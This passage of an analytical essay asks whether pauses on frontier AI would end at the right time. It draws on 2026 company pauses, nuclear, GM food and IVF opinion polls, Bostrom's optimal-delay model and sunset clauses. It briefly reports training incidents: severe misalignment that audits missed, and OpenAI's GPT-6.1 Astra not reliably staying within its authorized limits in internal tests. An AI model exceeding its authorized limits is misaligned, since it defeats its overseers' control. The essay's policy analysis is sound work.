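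The training pause applied to the reinforcement learning environments that Anthropic considered riskier. On 31 August the company announced that it would resume cyber testing, with new rules for outside testers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that an independent review by METR was still only planned, so Anthropic had judged its own fixes.

Anthropic had reason to distrust that judgement, because its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment, as it acknowledged in September. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In September Anthropic was still repairing some training environments and removing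 others, so part of the summer pause had no clear end.

### Limits that outlasted the pauses

OpenAI resumed training in October under a new restriction. Its frontier models now train without internet access, and the company intends to keep the restriction until it considers its safeguards adequate. It based the decision partly on the security of the internet's infrastructure, which it can't repair by itself, so the restriction could outlast the 11-day pause by years. There may also be little pressure to lift it, because models can practise some searches on a stored copy of the web.

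OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved in the September incident, although the reward signal had already penalised the behaviour. Instead, it planned a new training run with additional alignment measures.

GPT-6.1 Astra was further along when OpenAI shelved it. The company had planned a public release in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 23 November, Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) still described the release as abandoned.

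This is a small version of the ratchet that Higgs described. But OpenAI kept its new limits because it had found real weaknesses, so they are not yet examples of excessive caution. They would be if the safeguards improved and OpenAI still kept the limits.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Before any of these pauses, Anthropic had given up a formal commitment to pause. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace.

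Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of regular risk reports and a public set of goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals for security, protection against misuse, alignment and public policy. Missing a goal may embarrass the company, but it does not oblige the company to stop training.

Anthropic's old pledge was a restriction with a demanding exit condition, and the company repealed it without having reported any training pause under it. As the third camp would predict, Anthropic did so because of competition, not because it had concluded that the danger was smaller.

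Yet Anthropic paused several times in the ten months after it dropped the pledge. It could do so because a delay of a few weeks need not put a company behind its competitors, while a promise to stop for as long as safety requires might. Amodei still maintains that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, though the company alone would make that judgment too.

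### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. No incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay was Anthropic's contribution to the slower pace Amodei had called for in September.

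Anthropic used the time to strengthen its security and moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to the dozens who had already moved, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and suspended general release of new ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

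Amodei considers six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. That decision should be more informative than the earlier ones, because the company can't show that the work is finished by fixing a particular fault. If Anthropic extends the delay while its rivals keep training, it will show that a company can keep up a precaution at some commercial risk. If it starts on time, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether safety had improved enough or the company was no longer willing to wait.

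### Why short company pauses say little about mandated ones

OpenAI and Anthropic lost research time while they were paused, and they could end the pauses themselves. A regulator would lose none, so it would have much less reason to hurry. The companies' quick resumptions are therefore weak evidence that a government would lift a pause as readily.

The pauses also show that a company may resume too soon. The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI let its largest run go ahead, and was the first since the company strengthened its security. The later discovery of flaws in nearly every outside connection suggests that the August checks missed a good deal. OpenAI might have found those flaws in August if it had extended the pause, though it might have needed the September incident to know where to look.

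Neither company's pause bound its rivals. In Bostrom's scenario, the leading developer slows down until a competitor catches up, but OpenAI and Anthropic resumed long before they would have used up a lead of several months. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had proposed that if one developer's model failed an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, every participating developer would pause related work and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. Pausing together would remove much of the pressure to resume early, but developers would also be under much less pressure to ever resume.

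In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, likewise proposed that companies agree on a common capability limit until they can monitor their models better. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. By early December no such agreement was in force, so nobody knows how companies would behave under one.

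The 2026 pauses also mostly concerned faults that engineers could find and repair, such as a gap in a network restriction. When OpenAI lost confidence in a particular model, it did not resume work on it, abandoning the September model and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can give up a model when it can train another, but a general ban would prevent that. Regulators who distrusted the models themselves might also have no repair to cite as a reason for lifting the ban.

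## Whether public fear of a technology fades

Officials who cannot point to a fix would find it easier to lift a ban on AI models if the public had stopped fearing the models. The second camp expects such fear to last, and its favourite example is nuclear power. Pollsters have asked Americans about nuclear power since the 1960s, so there is data to check whether that fear has lasted.

### What makes a risk frightening

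In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked small groups of students, League of Women Voters members, businesspeople and risk experts to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The laypeople did not believe that nuclear power killed many people in a normal year, but they thought a bad year could be catastrophic.

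The groups also rated each item on qualities such as how new it was and whether people chose to run the risk. Slovic later extended the work to 81 hazards and 18 qualities. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so he used factor analysis, a statistical method, to reduce them to a few underlying scales. Two scales, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the differences. Dread combines lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power came near the top for dread and well above average for unfamiliarity. Slovic reported in *Perception of risk* (1987) that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

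These scales help explain why the reaction to an accident may depend little on the number of deaths. People learn almost nothing new about trains from a crash that kills dozens, but after a small accident with a dreaded and unfamiliar technology, they may conclude that nobody really understands it and that worse will follow. Slovic called this warning the accident's signal value.

Fear of a rare disaster can reasonably last for generations. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that reactors are badly designed and have a serious accident every five years on average, and a 90 percent chance that they are well designed and have one every hundred years. If an accident happens this year, she should raise the chance of bad design to about 69 percent. It would then take about fourteen years without an accident to bring her back to 10 percent. If accidents were ten times rarer in both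 cases, it would take about 156 years.

An accident may also make a technology more familiar. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared two small surveys from just before and just after the accident. Dread rose, but people also felt they knew more about the risk and rated its severity lower.

### Avoidance that outlasts the evidence

Here, stigma means avoidance that persists after the evidence of danger has weakened. In *Coping with Stigma*, Kunreuther and Slovic (1999) use the word more broadly, for the shunning of anything that seems unduly dangerous, and accept that a restaurant with a dirty kitchen deserves to be stigmatized. One of their examples fits the narrower meaning. Experts told people living near a landfill in the Los Angeles area that its smells were harmless, and a state survey found no more cancer, liver disease or death there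 than in similar places. Many residents still believed the landfill was dangerous.

Kunreuther and Slovic attribute much of this to trust, which takes years to build and can disappear after one mishap, sometimes for good. They suggest letting local people inspect a risky facility regularly. An industry can sometimes solve the problem more easily by giving up the thing people fear. When a television report in 1989 linked Alar, a chemical used on apples, to cancer, millions of Americans stopped buying apples, and growers claimed losses of over $100 million. The growers soon stopped using Alar and could still grow apples, whereas nuclear companies can't operate without radioactivity.

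It can be hard to tell stigma from prudence at the time. In 1999 Kunreuther and Slovic could not say whether Europeans had overreacted to mad cow disease by avoiding British beef. The human form of the disease eventually killed about 180 people in Britain, far fewer than the worst forecasts but enough to show that the fear had some basis.

### American opinion on nuclear power

Some Americans feared nuclear power before its first famous accident. In 1964, 45 percent thought it would benefit mankind and 28 percent thought it would be a curse, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*.

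The longest-running polls on nuclear power use different questions. ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) gives answers since 1976 to a question about "building more nuclear power plants at this time". *Poll*, by Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues, gives CBS's figures on approval of new plants. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* covers the use of nuclear energy as a source of electricity, which people can favour without wanting more reactors.

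| Percentage in favour | More plants (ABC) | New plants (CBS) | Use (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–77 | 61 | 69 | – |
| May 1979, after Three Mile Island | 52 | – | – |
| April 1983 | 27 | – | – |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 19 | 34 | – |
| 1994 | – | – | 57 |
| 2008 | 44 | 57 | – |
| 2010 | – | – | 62 |
| 2011, after Fukushima | 33 | 43 | – |
| 2016 | – | – | 44 |
| 2025 | – | – | 61 |

The Three Mile Island accident changed public opinion less than people tend to think. In October 1978, five months before the accident, a Harris poll found that 56 percent of respondents opposed a nuclear plant in their community and 35 percent supported one. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reports that the figures hardly moved when another survey repeated the question just after the accident. Support in ABC's polls fell furthest between 1980 and 1983, from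 47 to 27 percent, when there was no comparable accident. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because ABC changed its polling partner between those years.

Chernobyl had a clearer effect. Support for building more nuclear plants fell from 28 percent four days after the explosion to 19 percent three weeks later, and was still only 22 percent in 1990. It recovered slowly to 44 percent in 2008, then fell eleven points after Fukushima. Even then, most people did not call American reactors unsafe, but only 23 percent called nuclear plants "very safe" in an ABC News/Washington Post poll. Among those who did, 84 percent wanted more plants, compared with 33 percent of those who called them "somewhat safe". Evidence that moves people from "unsafe" to "somewhat safe" may therefore do little to help a restricted industry.

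Most Americans polled by Gallup still supported nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident. Opponents did not become a majority until 2016, when Riffkin's *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy* reported 54 percent opposed and 44 percent in favor. There had been no new accident, but energy was cheap. Gallup has noticed that support tends to rise and fall with the price of oil, so the recovery to 61 percent by 2025 may be due as much to people's energy bills as to fading fear.

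Americans have also become less opposed to nuclear plants in their area. Gallup (2026) reports that 34 percent favoured one and 63 percent opposed it in 2001, compared with 45 and 53 percent in March 2026. Among people aged 18 to 34, who are too young to remember Chernobyl, 50 percent were in favour, against 39 percent of those aged 55 and over. Fear may fade partly as the people who felt it die. However, the gap between the sexes was much larger, with 60 percent of men and 31 percent of women in favour, and memories of Chernobyl can't explain it.

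A technology can also keep its reputation for being unpopular after most people have come to favour it. Bisconti Research (2026) found that 77 percent of Americans favoured nuclear energy but only 58 percent thought their community did, and it attributes the gap to lingering stigma. Bisconti's support figures are well above Gallup's on nearly the same question, partly because they have no undecided category. A politician who misjudges voters in the same way may keep a restriction that few of them want.

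### German opinion on nuclear power

West Germans turned sharply against new reactors after Chernobyl, and after Fukushima most Germans approved of the decision to leave nuclear power. Forty years after Chernobyl, 42 percent still said the accident had changed their attitude, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Umfrage* (2026).

The energy crisis of 2022 changed many Germans' minds about nuclear power, though how many depends on the question pollsters asked. In a Spiegel poll that August, 78 percent wanted to keep the last three reactors running until the following summer and 67 percent wanted five more years, but only 41 percent wanted new plants and 52 percent were against them (World Nuclear News' *Wide public support for keeping German reactors online, say polls*). In another survey after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 44 percent supported nuclear power until renewable energy could meet demand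 (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Energy Mix in Germany*).

By March 2026, 53 percent of Germans called the country's nuclear exit wrong and 40 percent called it right. Seventy percent had little or no worry about a serious reactor accident in Europe, and SINUS-Institut's *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026) puts the share who did worry at 22 percent. Yet only 39 percent named nuclear power as a source Germany should use in future, well behind solar and wind. So most Germans are no longer very afraid of reactors, but that has not made most of them want nuclear power. They may think other sources are cheaper or cleaner.

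### Modified food in Europe

Europeans disliked genetically modified food more in 2010 than they had in the mid-1990s. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, 23 percent agreed with encouraging its development and 61 percent disagreed. When another Eurobarometer survey asked about a list of possible food risks, 66 percent said they worried about genetically modified organisms in food.

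In 2019 only 27 percent of people named genetically modified ingredients as a concern, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the 2010 result because the question had changed. In 2010 people rated each risk separately, so they could worry about everything, whereas in 2019 they picked their main concerns from a list. Supporters of the technology nonetheless like to cite the 2019 figure as a collapse in fear. Genetically modified food has probably become less prominent in people's minds, since the protests and headlines have mostly stopped, but they would not necessarily eat it willingly. Only about 4 percent picked gene editing in 2019, largely because few had heard of it, which may have made it easier for legislators to exempt some edited plants from the old rules.

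### A fear that faded

In 1969 most Americans told the pollster Harris that making babies in a laboratory was against God's will. Scientists and ethicists also feared that the children would have severe defects. In July 1978 an English woman gave birth to Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Within weeks, Gallup found 60 percent of Americans in favour of the procedure and 28 percent against. In 2024, 82 percent called it morally acceptable.

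IVF had several advantages over nuclear power in winning public acceptance. Each healthy baby provided evidence against the main fear within nine months. Infertile couples knew what they stood to gain, and their friends could meet the children. Although IVF was unfamiliar too, a mistake would harm one family rather than a continent. Millions of births could therefore settle whether the method was reasonably safe.

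### When fear and law part company

People who cite nuclear power often confuse the claim that public fear lasts with the claim that the law stays strict after fear has gone. American polls are evidence against the strong form of the first claim, that fear never fades. Fear of nuclear power lasted for decades after Chernobyl but did weaken, and neither Fukushima nor the low point in public support in 2016 permanently stopped the recovery.

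Germany is better evidence for the second claim. Two thirds of people in the August 2022 poll wanted five more years from the remaining reactors, and parliament gave them three and a half months. The ban on new reactors is a different matter, because most people in that poll agreed with it. In Switzerland, which bans new reactors, 59 percent now call new-generation plants sensible, according to SRF's *Atomkraft*, and parliament is debating whether to allow them again. (The electricity industry paid for the poll.)

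IVF shows that a restriction can survive without public fear. From 1975 the US government could fund IVF research only with the approval of an ethics board. The board judged such research acceptable in 1979, but the government let the board lapse in 1980 and never replaced it. This blocked federal funding until Congress dropped the requirement in 1993, fifteen years after Gallup had found majority support for IVF. Private clinics continued to treat patients throughout. Since 1996 Congress has barred funding for research that destroys embryos, but this later rule does have public support, because many Americans still object to such research on moral grounds.

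The European rules on planting genetically modified crops are an intermediate case. They have outlasted the peak of public alarm, but the surveys can't show that people would now accept the crops.

Legislatures can also loosen restrictions on a technology while the public opposes it. Wisconsin repealed its restrictions on new reactors in April 2016, just after the only Gallup poll to find a national majority against nuclear energy. Nobody was planning to build a reactor in the state, so few people felt strongly enough to oppose the repeal.

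### Attitudes to AI

The best repeated question on AI comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, rose to 52 percent in 2023, and then stayed almost level, at 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. The increase came in the first year of ChatGPT, when millions of people were trying a chatbot for the first time. Greater familiarity with AI has evidently not reduced public concern yet.

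In 2026 many pollsters asked about data centres instead. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48 percent of Americans were strongly opposed. Fewer opposed a nuclear plant. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, puts opposition in August at 65 percent overall and 52 percent among Republicans. When the researchers asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28 percent of the answers mentioned environmental damage, 15 percent quality of life, 13 percent distrust of AI and its industry, and 10 percent utility bills.

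More than half of voters in NBC's exit poll that November said the issue weighed heavily in their vote, but reports differ on what the issue was. Lau and colleagues mention both AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres, which 23 percent of voters called crucial to their vote and 33 percent a major factor. If the question asked only about data centres, some of those voters may have been thinking about their water supply rather than superintelligence. Concerns about the two do overlap, however. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a local data centre.

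Slovic's theory predicts that people will treat an event like the July attack on Hugging Face as a sign of worse to come. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asked the same question shortly before and after the attack, so its effect is unknown. In the August survey, a few weeks later, most of the objections that people volunteered were still about things like water and noise. Other events of the year may have mattered more to people who follow AI than to everyone else.

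These polls are a fairly good guide to what politicians will do next, since candidates can see that opposing data centres wins votes, but they don't reliably show how many people want to halt AI itself. In 2025 and 2026, most Americans favoured nuclear energy and most opposed having a nuclear plant nearby. They could similarly want better AI but no data centre nearby.

The polls can't show how long fear would last during a pause, either. Pew's series covers only five years, whereas support for new nuclear plants was still below its mid-1970s level more than twenty years after Chernobyl. No one has yet had to go without frontier AI long enough to miss it, as Germans missed cheap energy in 2022. Objections to noise and water use would remain even if researchers made AI safe, so limits on data centres could outlast the fear of AI.

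## What delay costs in lives and welfare

When a limit on AI outlasts the danger, people lose whatever better AI would have done for them in the meantime. Nobody can measure that loss yet. Economists have estimated what people lost through slow drug approval, the long wait for Golden Rice and Germany's reactor closures. In each case, they disagree mostly about what would have happened otherwise.

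### Drugs that arrived late

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman estimated what Americans lost through the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. Using data from before the law, he predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without it. They actually introduced about 16. He valued the missing drugs by how much people had been willing to pay for earlier ones, then subtracted what the law had saved them on drugs that didn't work. By his estimate, the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

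Peltzman's prediction is weak because drug research was becoming less productive in other countries too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s. It fell about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. The American law could therefore account for roughly a twofold decline. Peltzman also valued drugs by their sales, which is doubtful because sales reflect what doctors believed about a drug, and Congress had acted because doctors were often wrong.

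Company fees began funding faster drug reviews at the FDA in 1992. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner was worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took away at most 56,000. The first figure is an estimated economic gain converted into years of life, not a count of patients who lived longer. Rushed reviews may also do harm that withdrawals don't capture. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline, although the FDA disputed the data.

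Caution also protected people. Thalidomide injured an estimated 5,000 babies in West Germany, which had about 55 million people. At the same rate, the United States would have had about 16,000 cases, but it had about 17. The true number avoided is probably lower, since West Germans could buy the drug without a prescription. But Frances Kelsey held thalidomide back under the older safety law, so the injuries avoided are not evidence for the effectiveness requirement that Congress added in 1962. She could have been right to delay the drug even if Peltzman was right about the 1962 law.

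### Golden Rice and German coal

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that the delay in approving Golden Rice in India led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life over a decade. It also calculates that the delay made sense only if Indian officials believed approval would carry hidden costs of at least $199 million a year.

Wesseler and Zilberman estimate a loss of about 140,000 years of life annually. Stein, Sachdev and Qaim had earlier estimated, in *Potential impact and cost-effectiveness of Golden Rice* (2006), that the rice would save about 200,000 to 1.4 million healthy years annually once people were eating it widely, depending on how many ate it and how much vitamin A they got from it. The main objection to Wesseler and Zilberman is that they treat the rice as available from the early 2000s, although breeders still had years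 of work to do on it, so opponents are not to blame for the whole loss.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha trained a statistical model on hourly records of German power stations to predict what each would have produced if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power. In a 2019 draft, they estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and cost $12 billion a year in total. In the published version, they lowered that cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from deaths. They thought the exit would have looked worthwhile only if officials had greatly overestimated the risk of a nuclear accident.

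They assume that the rest of German energy policy would have been the same without the phase-out. If giving up nuclear power made voters more willing to pay for wind and solar, a Germany that kept its reactors might have built fewer turbines and later burned more coal than in their model. Still, this is the most reliable of the estimates, because the reactors existed and engineers knew what they could produce. The other estimates involve Golden Rice, which existed only in early versions, and drugs that companies never developed, most of which nobody can name.

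Frontier AI is most like the missing drugs. If better AI could prevent 1 percent of the roughly 62 million deaths each year, a year's delay would lead to about 620,000 more deaths. But nobody knows the right percentage, or how soon after a launch the benefits would begin.

### Bostrom's formula for the best delay

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom makes explicit assumptions about these unknowns. Without superintelligence, people die at a steady rate of 1/40 a year, which gives them 40 more years on average. After a successful launch, the rate drops to 1/1400, about that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. A failed launch kills everyone at once. The chance of failure starts at p₀, and safety research removes a fixed fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year.

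If m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after the launch, the delay that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ], where r = −ln(1 − g).

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best course is to launch immediately.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year. Then *r* is 0.223, the expression in brackets is 2.04, and the best delay is 3.2 years, by which time the risk is down to 9.8 percent. Launching immediately gives people 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years, while waiting 3.2 years gives them about 1,169. After that, another year of research would remove only about two percentage points of risk, and about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year.

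### If the pause might never end

The formula assumes that the pause ends on time. Bostrom warns that a pause could become permanent, but he does not include that risk in his model. The following calculation extends his model to include it. If the pause has a chance *s* of never ending, people can expect (1 − s) × 1,169 + s × 40 years. This exceeds the 1,120 years from immediate launch only when *s* is below about 4 percent.

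| | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Best delay | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| Expected years of life, immediate launch | 1,120 | 700 |
| Expected years of life, best delay | 1,169 | 1,059 |
| Expected years of life, no launch ever | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of permanence that cancels the gain | 4% | 35% |
| Same, if only humanity's long-run future counts | 11% | 45% |
| Longest pause that still beats immediate launch | 7.7 years | 29 years |

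At 20 percent risk, a pause is worthwhile only if it is at least about 22 times as likely to end as to become permanent, because a temporary pause would give people only 49 more years of life, while a permanent one would deprive them of more than a thousand. At 50 percent, waiting gains so much that even a one-in-three chance of permanence would be tolerable.

A pause that does end can also cancel the gain by ending late. In the 20 percent case, people alive today would do better with an immediate launch than with a pause that overran by five years, even if safety research went well throughout. Matthew Barnett's figure of 10 to 50 percent can't be used as *s*, the chance that a pause already under way never ends, because it measures something else.

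A pause may also be more likely to become permanent the longer it lasts, as officials and voters get used to it. If each year of waiting carries a 1 percent chance that the pause becomes permanent, the best delay in the 20 percent case falls from 3.2 years to 1.9, and if the yearly chance is 4 percent, it falls to zero.

The long-run row in the table leaves out deaths during the pause and counts a permanent ban as no better than extinction. That is pessimistic, because people might still build a good future without superintelligence. If that future were half as good as one with superintelligence, the 11 percent limit would rise to about 25 percent.

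### How much depends on the inputs

These limits depend heavily on the assumptions. The next table starts from the 20 percent case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best delay | Chance of permanence that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 years | 4% |
| Risk falls 10% a year | 8 months | Under 0.1% |
| Risk falls 50% a year | 2.6 years | 12% |
| Success adds 20 years of life, not 1,360 | 8 years | 46% |
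| People discount future years by 3% a year | 3.7 years | 16% |

Several readers complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. Assuming a longer lifespan makes little difference, since even a million years leaves the limit at about 4 percent, but assuming a shorter one changes the result a great deal. If superintelligence cured some diseases but not ageing, people would have much less to lose from a permanent ban, and a fairly careless pause could still be worthwhile.

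In the model, everyone also gets the longer life. One reader suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might get it, in which case the average would hardly change. Medicine could improve without superintelligence, which would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom considers a case in which age-related decline is about to drop by 90 percent anyway. Fifty years of waiting would then expose people to no more risk of death than ten years does now, and he thinks a delay that long might make sense.

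The rate of safety progress matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a far more optimistic figure than a fifth a year. In its main scenario, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months, or cut it by about 94 percent a year. The paper bases this rate on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on data.

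The same paper estimates what customers would give up. Under its proposed policy, a company does only safety research at first, then develops its models on the original schedule with a later start. If safety research has the lowest productivity the policy can tolerate, customers lose all the value of the company's services over two years and 13 percent of it over five. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. Anyone who believes figures like these will consider a pause of a year or so a small loss, provided it ends.

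Progress is also unlikely to be steady. In a fuller version of his model, Bostrom assumes that research speeds up greatly once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can test that system and use it in the research. Progress is very fast for weeks or months and fairly fast for perhaps another year, until the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years. An equally long pause before that point would delay the benefits just as much but leave the launch less safe than the later pause would.

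### People not yet born

Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, and he says he might never write an analysis that includes them. One reader objected that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom wrote, in reply to a different criticism, that he would not endorse a view that counts only existing people, all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

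Giving future people even a little weight changes the answer a great deal. Another reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and could still expect about 1,008 years of life. (The same reader found an error in Bostrom's published results. For a 95 percent risk that falls 1 percent a year, the best delay is about 31 years, not 14.)

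Someone who cares only about humanity's long-run future would wait even longer. If AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year, and other dangers such as engineered pandemics carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, their best delay is about 17 years. The highest chance of a permanent pause they could accept rises from 11 percent to about 18 percent. People who want a long pause for the sake of future generations can therefore go somewhat above the table's limits, but they can't ignore the chance of permanence.

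### Longer lives or more money

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that raises living standards by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about six times average annual consumption per person, and this multiple rises as people get richer. In his model, society should stop running the AI once the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is ten in this example.

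In Jones's model, how long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead has a ceiling, a common alternative assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer and having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it should not start at all in either case. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover pauses, and a correction the following year found that some pauses were worthwhile after all. Jones warns that none of his results are predictions or recommendations (Stanford GSB Insights, 2024).

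Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens lives, because an extra year of healthy life does not lose its value the way an extra dollar does. This exception explains most of his disagreement with Bostrom. Jones's example puts a ceiling on well-being, so even unlimited wealth would make life only about a sixth better than it is for the average American now, and nobody should accept more than a 14 percent risk of extinction to get it. If AI made people richer but did not lengthen their lives, and launching it carried a 20 percent risk of extinction, a permanent ban would be better than an immediate launch.

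## How to write a restriction that can be lifted

In the calculation based on Bostrom's model, a pause that begins at a 20 percent risk of extinction is worthwhile only if there is less than about a 4 percent chance that it never ends. The people who draft the pause can influence that chance by setting an end date, stating what evidence would end the pause and deciding who must agree. But most provisions that help a government end a pause at the right time also make it easier to end one too early.

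### Expiry dates

A sunset clause keeps a restriction from lasting through inertia alone. Opponents of a permanent rule have to get a repeal through every committee and both houses, but a rule with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters win a vote to renew it. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites research suggesting that bills with such clauses are also more likely to become law. Campaigners for a halt may therefore have to choose between a temporary halt and none.

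American states have tried automatic expiry on a large scale, mostly for agencies. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982, according to McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*. A Texas agency closes automatically on a date fixed by law unless legislators vote to renew it, usually for twelve more years, as the state's Sunset Advisory Commission explains in *What does “Sunset” mean?*

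Few agencies have closed under sunset laws. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* reports that states terminated about 13 percent of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989. Those terminated in Texas were mostly minor, and many closed in the first few years. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, counts 78 Texas agencies dissolved since 1977, but the state moved 41 of them into other agencies. When the bill to renew the transport department failed in 2009, legislators held a special session to save the department, according to the Texas Comptroller. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that agencies learned to survive reviews, which then became routine.

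A legislature can let a rule lapse more easily than it can close a transport department. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of new assault weapons and large magazines for ten years, after the House first approved the ban by 216 votes to 214. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it, but only as an amendment to a bill that then failed. House leaders never held a vote on an extension, and the ban expired that September, although polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it.

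Surveillance powers have lasted much longer. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001 and set several of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made most of them permanent. It gave two others a new end date and repeatedly postponed it. In 2015 it renewed those two with tighter limits, after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. They lapsed only in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on another renewal.

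Intelligence officials used the surveillance powers and warned of what might happen without them, so a legislator who let the powers lapse risked being blamed for the next attack. No agency depended on the gun ban in that way, and its opponents were well organised. If frontier training were halted, an agency would warn of catastrophe and a rich industry would demand that the halt end, so neither case is a reliable guide. But the surveillance renewals suggest that a sunset clause does little to end a restriction while legislators still fear being blamed for lifting it.

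### Whether automatic expiry favours developers

A sunset clause would favor developers who want a restriction to end, because they would have to block only one renewal. They could buy chips in the meantime and be ready to train on the day the restriction lapsed. They might not even need a majority, since opponents of the gun ban won by preventing a vote.

Renewal bills also attract lobbyists because legislators feel they have to pass them. The Texas Public Policy Foundation complains that special interests have used the reviews to expand government. An AI company could offer to stop fighting a renewal in exchange for an exemption or a clause that preempts state law.

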